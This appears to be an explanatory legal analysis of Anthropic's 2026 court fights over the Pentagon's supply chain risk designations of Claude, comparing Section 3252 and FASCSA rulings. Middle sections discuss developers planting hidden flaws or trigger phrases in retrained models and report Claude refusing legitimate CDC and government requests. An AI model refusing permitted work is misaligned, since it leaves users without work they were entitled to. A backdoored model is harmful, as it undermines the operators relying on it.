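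The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

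Both sides also argued in public. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Later that month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that the company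 "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation letter on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day, along with a second letter that relied on Section 4713.

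### How the agencies cut off Claude

GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule and suspended all Claude models on USAi, a service through which it offers AI to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". In the following week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

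The agencies were following the president's post and did not claim to have found a fault in Claude. Some contractors reacted similarly. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they lasted.

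Lin stopped most of this on March 26. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive and barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the department from lawfully switching to another AI provider. The injunction took effect on April 2. GSA announced the next day that it was restoring Claude to its own chat tool, its services for other agencies and the Schedule, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

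### What Section 3252 allows

Congress passed the provision in 2010 as part of a defense act because it feared that attackers could reach military systems through the global technology trade, for instance by planting malicious code in a component. Under the statute, a supply chain risk exists if an "adversary" might sabotage a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or degrade it. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions described such adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

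A covered system is a national security system, such as one used in intelligence, in commanding forces or in a weapon. The Secretary can exclude a source from supplying these systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The exclusion can also apply to information technology bought for inclusion in such a system, if tampering with it could endanger the system. It does not apply to equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally.

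Before excluding anyone, the Secretary must complete three steps:

1. Consult procurement officials and other relevant officials. The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from specified officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.
2. Determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
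3. Notify the relevant committees of Congress, explaining which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not do.

Unlike the debarment rules, the statute does not require the Pentagon to hear from the supplier before excluding it. Lin presumed that Congress left this out because most adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. The internal steps are therefore the main safeguard against a mistake.

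Section 3252 gives the Secretary no power over other agencies or over a contractor's unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity". According to Wiley, they told the court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, and that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. Under that reading, a contractor could also use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade it in some other way. This concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a company that wanted to sabotage a weapon could do so through the code its model wrote.

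### The memorandum, and what a developer can reach

The Pentagon made its case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it after months of negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the company could interfere with Claude after delivery, that the model could deteriorate or contain hidden flaws, and that Anthropic had become too hostile to trust.

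Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought its restrictions had been violated. This would be a serious danger if Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, where it could close an account or substitute a different model. But for the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or to a main contractor. Two Anthropic executives stated in court declarations that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government offered no evidence to contradict those declarations.

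Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was only a promise in a contract. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government had dropped the original claim and told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

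Michael wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. According to the company's evidence, a deployed model does not change on its own. It may become less useful as the facts it learned go out of date, but that happens to every supplier's model and involves no tampering.

The most plausible technical concern was that Anthropic could hide a flaw in the next version of Claude. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one, and each replacement gives a dishonest developer a chance to plant a flaw. However, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test every new model with prompts that imitate its intended uses, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The Pentagon also decides when to install the replacement. The government did not show that the tests would miss a planted flaw, and it did not claim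 that its own audit of Claude had found any wrongdoing.

Lin's conclusion here depends on what the government failed to prove. She did not find that testing catches everything. Testing might well miss a secret trigger phrase, and the Pentagon could have made a more serious case with expert evidence on that point. But the argument would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

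**Trust.** That left only Anthropic's conduct to distinguish it from other developers. Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Few commanders would accept such a term, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject it. But Anthropic made the demand openly in a negotiation, and the Pentagon could refuse it by not signing.

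Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to another Pentagon vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

In court the government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC suspected malice. Still, the incident shows that safety restrictions a developer trains into a model can block legitimate government work even when nobody intends it, whereas a usage policy cannot. Testing before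 deployment is a good way to find such refusals.

### Why the designation broke the statute

Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because the statute concerns covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term. She reasoned that if distrust were enough, the conditions Congress placed on the Secretary would mean nothing.

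The government replied that the court should defer to the Pentagon because predicting supply chain risks is its specialty. Lin answered that even the greatest deference requires some concrete basis for suspecting sabotage. The government theorized that a company angry at losing a negotiation might "poison" its next model, but it could not point to anything Anthropic had done or planned that made this likely.

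A broader version of the government's argument is that an army has a supply problem if it depends on a supplier whose terms may block a mission, even if the supplier is completely honest. This would explain why Hegseth could threaten at the same meeting to declare Anthropic both essential to national security and a threat to it, which Lin considered contradictory. But Section 3252 covers sabotage and subversion, not dependence on a difficult supplier. The Pentagon can deal with that dependence by buying from someone else.

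Hegseth also skipped most of the safeguards. He declared several times that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contains no example of one that the Pentagon had considered. He did not discuss any in his six identical letters to congressional committees either. Lin inferred that he had recited the legal standard without applying it. The obvious alternative was to end the contracts and replace Claude through ordinary procurement, with the help Amodei had offered.

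The government answered that ordinary procurement would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern, and she pointed to the rule that restricts subcontracts with debarred companies. That rule only partly answers the government's argument, because it covers only companies that an agency has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar, or that have agreed to be excluded. But if subcontracting was the concern, the Pentagon could have said so in March and explained why terms in its main contracts would not address it.

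The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The regulations assign it to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, who had not been involved in the negotiations. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved AI risk assessments to his office, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulations. The error matters because an independent assessor would have had less reason to treat hard bargaining as a security threat.

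The government called these errors harmless, arguing there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Lin replied that better information might have changed the Secretary's mind or led Congress to intervene.

She also found the designation arbitrary, because the stated reasons did not appear to be the real ones. February 27 was a Friday. Michael wrote his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The only earlier document was a contractor's background report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an agency had openly preferred one outcome from the start, but that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering.

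The Pentagon's later behavior also counted against it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here". In April, officials from several agencies discussed how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with applications in cybersecurity. The government submitted no evidence that it was only studying Mythos, though an agency might reasonably want to study a powerful model from a company it distrusts.

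### Free speech

To win its First Amendment claim, Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government did not contest the second point, but argued that the dispute was over a contract and involved no speech. Lin held that Amodei's public statements about how the government should use AI were speech on a matter of great public concern, even though they arose from a negotiation.

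She found direct evidence of motive in the posts of February 27 and in Michael's memorandum. Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Public criticism has no bearing on whether someone has tampered with a model, so citing it in a risk assessment badly damaged the government's case.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the dispute began only when the company refused the contract term. The sequence of events gives this some support, since Hegseth's threat on February 24 was conditional on the term and he did not ask Anthropic to stop talking.

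Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without raising a security concern, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract said. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

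Her second answer is difficult for the government because a signature would not have removed a real danger of sabotage. If a signature would have been enough, Hegseth was using the designation to win a negotiation. That would be an improper use of Section 3252 but not necessarily punishment for speech, so the statutory part of the ruling looks stronger than the First Amendment part.

The parties also disagreed about how much freedom the government has as a customer. Courts let it restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than that of the public, weighing its interest in doing its work against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because the government had not only stopped buying from Anthropic but also told private companies not to deal with it, even in work unrelated to the military. She added that the government would lose under the lenient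 test too, since a ban covering every agency and every defense contractor was far broader than a hypothetical risk to military systems could justify.

At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Due process

The government should also have told Anthropic of the charges and let it respond before acting. Lin thought this would have made a practical difference, because the memorandum's central claim came from a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Anthropic saw the memorandum only after it sued.

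The government argued that a chance to object afterwards was enough, since the letter of March 4 gave the company 30 days to appeal and it could also go to court. It also noted that Section 3252 sometimes allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon will often be able to act without warning, either because the matter is urgent or because the target is a foreign company without due process rights, but neither applied to Anthropic. Urgency would have been hard to argue, since Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Secrecy did not prevent a warning either, as the government had put its whole record on the public docket.

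### The judgment, and what the Pentagon may still do

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Lin declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the government from carrying them out. She annulled the Section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the steps other agencies had taken to implement the president's order. The government had asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction but leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai. She refused because Hesai's case involved only procedural mistakes, whereas correcting the procedure would not make Anthropic fit the statutory definition.

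The government won on some points. Lin found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had not taken final decisions that Anthropic could challenge under one of its procedural claims. Four others had not carried out the measures at all.

The judge also rejected the claim that the president had no power to issue his order. Anthropic cited several procurement statutes but did not show that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She ruled against the order because it was retaliatory and came without notice. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a president could order all agencies to stop using a product if he had a genuine security reason and heard from the supplier first.

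Like any customer, the Pentagon can still choose another vendor, lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and make "all lawful uses" a condition of new ones. It could also use Section 3252 against an American company if it had real evidence that the company might commit sabotage and followed the required steps.

This answers much of what the Pentagon's supporters say. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Lin did not dispute that. It is a good argument for refusing to buy Claude, but a weak one for labeling its maker an adversary or telling the Treasury and private companies to drop it.

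### After the ruling

Anthropic said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", and observers expected the government to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court paused the case in April until the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, but the Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

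Despite Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defense industry, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Her judgment did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which was still in force, so his announcement did not necessarily defy the ruling. While that designation stands, the California ruling mainly protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its dealings with defense contractors outside their Pentagon work.

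## The 2018 supply chain security law: the Acronis order and the appeals court ruling on Claude

The designation that survived the California ruling was made under a newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The two courts disagreed partly because FASCSA defines a supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252 does, and partly because the appeals judges were much more willing to accept the Pentagon's account of the danger.

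### How the government excludes a supplier under FASCSA

Congress passed FASCSA a year after it banned Kaspersky by name, creating a standing procedure for the next suspect supplier.

The act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from OMB, GSA, DHS, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Justice and Commerce Departments. The council can recommend an exclusion but cannot order one. The procedure has four steps:

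1. The council examines a supplier or a product, either on its own initiative or because an agency or an outsider has raised a concern.
2. If it decides to recommend action, it notifies the supplier and discloses its reasons as far as national security allows. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
3. The council sends its recommendation to three officials, with an explanation of why less intrusive measures would not be enough.
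4. Each official decides whether to issue an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold their most sensitive material.

An exclusion order stops agencies from buying the product, while a removal order requires them to remove it from systems they already run. If all three officials issue the same order, it covers the whole executive branch, and GSA helps remove the supplier from the Multiple Award Schedule. If only one official issues an order, the supplier can be barred from the CIA, for example, and still sell to the Department of Agriculture.

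### The Acronis order

The first public order under the act came in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed it. The order named Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, and applied only to intelligence contracts. Backup software is an understandable concern because it copies everything it protects and can write files back onto a machine, so a spy who controlled it would have much the same access as one who controlled an antivirus program. The government has not published its evidence against the company.

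A contract clause that the FAR Council issued in 2023 requires contractors to search SAM.gov, the government's contractor registration website, at least once every three months for new orders that apply to their contracts.

When a consulting firm with an intelligence contract learns of the Acronis order, it must make a "reasonable inquiry", as under the Huawei law, into whether it uses the software for that contract. If it finds Acronis on its analysts' laptops, it must report this to the contracting officer within three business days. Within ten more business days, it must explain what it has done about the problem and how it will prevent a repeat. It must also include the same duties in its subcontracts.

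The clause prohibits the product only in work on the affected contract. The consulting firm may keep using Acronis in work for a hospital or a bank, so the order is far milder than Part B of the Huawei law. But a firm that backs up all its laptops the same way may find it simpler to drop the product everywhere.

### The power of a single agency head

Section 4713 of Title 41, another part of FASCSA, lets the head of a single agency act without waiting for the council. Secretary Hegseth used this power at the Pentagon, and the heads of civilian agencies can use it too.

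The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first make a joint recommendation. The agency then notifies the supplier and gives it 30 days to respond. After that, the agency head must determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available. After also notifying Congress, the agency can refuse contracts to the supplier and bar its other contractors from using the supplier as a subcontractor on agency work.

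If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice, but must provide it and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency.

A supplier can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notification. The court may set the exclusion aside if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional or outside the agency's powers, if the agency did not follow the procedure, or if the record does not support it. The case skips the trial court that would normally hear it first, so the supplier has one round of review unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court agrees to hear the case.

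### A definition with a few words changed

Under FASCSA, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The risk must be that the person would do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it. The definition covers every stage from design to retirement.

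Most of this wording comes from Section 3252, which Congress had passed eight years earlier. But FASCSA replaces "an adversary" with "any person" and, at the end of the list of hostile acts, "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". "Subvert" almost always implies bad intent. "Manipulate" can imply it too, but it also has neutral uses, as when a surgeon manipulates a joint.

The government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from this. If Congress meant to cover only hostile acts by outsiders, it is hard to see why it replaced two words that made this clear. But Congress may have wanted to cover thieves and disloyal employees who work for no foreign power, and "any person" does that without treating an honest supplier as a threat.

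### From March to September

Anthropic filed its petition on March 9, five days after it received the designation. It used the 60-day route to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On March 11 it asked the court to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending.

Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused Anthropic's request on April 8, two weeks after Judge Lin had granted a similar one in California. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The same order granted Anthropic's alternative request for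 a fast schedule, and the court heard the case on May 19.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon gave Anthropic the chance to respond that it had not given earlier. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 the Secretary refused to reverse his decision. Anthropic then petitioned against the June decision. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes this petition as protective. Without it, the government could have argued that the June decision had replaced the March one and that nobody had challenged it in time. The court combined the two cases.

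Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the final round, and one, from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the designation ignored the plain meaning of Section 4713.

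### Why the majority did not care about motive

Katsas wrote the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049), and Rao joined it. He held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the statute.

Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote the definition to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority rejected this after a long analysis of the wording. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, gives the two dictionary meanings on which the ruling depends. To "manipulate" is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is to "decline to grant or allow", neither of which requires malice or secrecy.

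Given these meanings, the argument is that Anthropic controls Claude's design through training and uses that control to make Claude decline certain tasks, so if the Pentagon wants one of those tasks done, Anthropic has manipulated the design so as to deny a function. Katsas was willing to assume that the company has "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

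The text gives this reading some support beyond dictionary definitions. The word "maliciously" appears once in the list, modifying the introduction of unwanted functions. Congress would not have needed it there if every item already required malice. The phrase "any person" also plainly includes an American supplier.

The problem with the majority's reading of the definition is that it would also cover much ordinary business. A satellite company may blur certain sites in its pictures for all customers, and an accounting software company may design its program to lock when a customer stops paying. Both companies have designed a product not to do something a government user might want, so both would fit the definition, although nobody would call either product a supply chain attack.

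The majority's answer has to be that meeting the definition is only one of the conditions for exclusion. The agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. No official could seriously make that finding about a locked accounting program. But these conditions protect suppliers only if courts closely examine whether they are met, and the majority, as quoted by CCIA, gave the Pentagon "more deference" on "assessments of national security".

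### Retraining as a way to reach the model

In California, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in the Pentagon's systems. Katsas accepted that this might be true but did not think it helped Anthropic. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

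This is the majority's best practical point. The Pentagon can refuse an update, but a year-old language model is far behind its successors, so refusing every update means gradually giving up the product. A buyer that needs the next version depends on the developer's goodwill.

The majority also relied on past experience, writing that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Katsas described how Anthropic trains its models to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had told the court that Anthropic teaches Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Military commanders may reasonably wonder how the model will weigh those values when asked to help select targets.

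The Pentagon also had a more specific worry, prompted by the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. According to media reports, the company had asked Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question made the Pentagon doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. In the majority's view, the episode left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform when needed, and that uncertainty supported the exclusion. Lin had noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation.

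The majority's argument leaves out testing. Katsas described the danger that Claude would openly refuse a military task because its training discourages it. This is the kind of fault that testers are most likely to catch before installing a new version, because they can give Claude the task and see whether it refuses. A hidden flaw would be harder to detect, but that would be sabotage, and the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. Testing would still miss some refusals, because a war will produce requests that nobody thought to test, and a commander who gets a refusal at that point cannot wait for a better model.

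The argument also applies to every developer. OpenAI and Google train their models to refuse some requests and replace those models often, as Anthropic does. If retraining alone justified exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any of them. Anthropic differed in refusing to sign the "all lawful uses" term. The majority's reasoning therefore depends heavily on that refusal, even though signing a contract does not change how a developer trains its model.

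### A clean break instead of a narrower measure

The Pentagon had milder options. It could have ended its own contracts with Anthropic, or barred Claude from weapons and intelligence work while still allowing it in payroll offices. It could also have asked its main contractors where they used Claude and restricted only the uses that worried it.

The majority held that the Secretary did not have to go through these one by one. He wanted "a clean break" without the delay, expense and uncertainty of a "granular inquiry" into every contractor's use of the model. This makes sense, because the Pentagon has thousands of contractors, many of them do not know exactly which AI models their own suppliers use, and Claude would remain in place during a long survey.

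But the same reasoning would justify total exclusion in nearly every case, because an investigation is always slower than a ban. Congress required the agency head to find that milder measures are not "reasonably available". If an agency can meet that test by pointing out that milder measures take work, the test will prevent very few exclusions. Lin had found that Hegseth failed an almost identical test in Section 3252.

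### Notice after the fact

Hegseth had relied on the urgency exception to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. Anthropic argued that this was improper, and the six-month phase-out makes it hard to claim urgency.

The majority held that any mistake about this was harmless. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's materials in March, answered them, and lost in June. Since Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", the majority thought it could not show that an earlier hearing would have changed anything. They also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to give notice and a hearing after the exclusion.

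The practical argument for this is that sending the matter back would probably have been a formality, because the same Secretary would have read the same arguments and reached the same decision. The argument against it is that an official who has already announced a decision, on social media and in a letter to Congress, is much less open to persuasion than one who has not, which is the reason for holding a hearing first.

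The harmless-error ruling also makes the notice requirement hard to enforce. An agency can claim urgency, exclude the supplier, hold a hearing a few weeks later and reject the supplier's arguments. If the supplier then complains that it should have been heard earlier, the agency can cite the later hearing as evidence that an earlier one would not have changed the outcome. A supplier that wins the late hearing gets its business back, but this procedure gives it no remedy for the months it was excluded.

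### Speech or a contract dispute?

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. Lin had found that the government was punishing the company for that advocacy. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The judges had leaned this way in their April order, where they called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

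The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. A contract dispute with the Pentagon cannot explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, so punishment was a natural explanation. The D.C. Circuit could review only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which such a dispute explains fairly well.

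The two rulings overlap only in the evidence about the Pentagon's own decision. The D.C. Circuit's account of that decision fits the order of events better, but it does not explain why Michael's risk assessment mentioned Anthropic's hostility in the press.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the case should have ended with the definition. In her view Anthropic did not fit it, so the Pentagon had no power to act under Section 4713. (The case summary published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

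Henderson disagreed with Katsas about how to read a general word at the end of a list. Courts often assume that such a word takes its meaning from the words around it. If a sign forbids "knives, guns and other items" in a courtroom, a guard should not confiscate a pencil. In FASCSA, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and the word "otherwise" ties it to them. Henderson concluded that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and she found confirmation in the legislative history, which concerned "nefarious actors".

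Anthropic stated its two prohibitions openly, so it had deceived nobody. Henderson did not believe Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

She also pointed out that a law about supply chain risk requires officials to judge whether something bad might happen. But under the majority's definition, "manipulation" is certain once a contractor is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable, so officials have nothing left to assess. The Pentagon can learn about the danger by reading the contract and can avoid it by declining to sign.

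Other developers are likely to remember her warning in the dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A company that walks away from a negotiation normally loses only that deal. Under the majority's reading, it can also lose every subcontract on Pentagon work and be placed in the same legal category as a saboteur.

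The dissent has its own difficulties. The list also includes "extract data", which need not involve deceit, though the data would usually be stolen. Henderson's reading also gives less weight to the change from "subvert" to "manipulate". If the two words mean the same thing here, Congress changed the text for no reason. A defender of the dissent could answer that legislators often vary their wording without meaning much by it, and that someone would have commented at the time if the change had turned ordinary license terms into security threats.

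In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) writes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats. He admits that legislative history does not decide a case. But legislative history seems more useful than a dictionary here, because the dictionary gives both an innocent and a sinister meaning of "manipulate", and a court needs some other reason to choose between them.

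### The two rulings side by side

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, because that section has a narrower definition. But it said her ruling does not control the outcome under FASCSA.

| | California ruling on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a threat | An "adversary", which a supplier does not become by insisting on a contract term | "Any person", including the supplier |
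| Motive | The law concerns covert, hostile acts | Irrelevant |
| Systems covered | National security systems | The agency's information technology more generally, including contractors' work for it |
| Procedure | The Pentagon skipped required steps and should have heard Anthropic first | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic had a hearing later |
| Result | Designation annulled | Exclusion upheld |

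The Pentagon has little reason to use Section 3252, which covers fewer systems and requires showing that an adversary is involved, when the broader law lets it exclude a supplier from all its information technology without showing hostility. The ruling also matters outside the Pentagon, because the same definition applies when a civilian agency head uses Section 4713 or when the council recommends a government-wide order. A health agency would find it harder than the Pentagon to show that an exclusion protects national security, but it would not have to show that the supplier meant harm.

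### Could an agency exclude a careless supplier?

Neither court had to consider a well-meaning developer with poor security. Suppose intruders break into Northfield, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, and this time reach the servers it uses to release finished models. Northfield is embarrassed and wants to fix the problem.

An agency could probably use FASCSA against Northfield, largely regardless of the dispute between Katsas and Henderson. The definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage the product, and that person can be an intruder. An intruder who secretly alters a model commits the kind of deceptive act that Henderson required, so Northfield's good intentions would not protect it even on her reading.

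Section 3252 could also cover the case if the Pentagon uses the model in a national security system. The likely intruder would have to be an adversary, which a foreign intelligence service clearly is and a criminal gang might be. Under Lin's reasoning, the Pentagon would need a concrete basis for its fear, such as evidence that foreign hackers had targeted Northfield and could reach the model through the gap in its defenses. A low score on a security questionnaire would not be enough.

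Even under the majority's broad meaning of "manipulate", a company that leaves a server unpatched is not skillfully arranging or controlling anything. Its carelessness matters under the definition because someone else might exploit it, so the agency still has to describe how that person could get from the weakness to the product the agency uses.

That is also why the theft of a model is a harder case than tampering. If thieves only copy Northfield's weights, the agency's own copy works as before. The phrase "extract data" covers the theft only if the extraction serves to spy on, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information on it. The agency would have to argue that the thieves could study the stolen copy to find ways of hijacking the one in government use. This argument is plausible for an agent that reads outside email, but much less so for a model that works offline on public documents.

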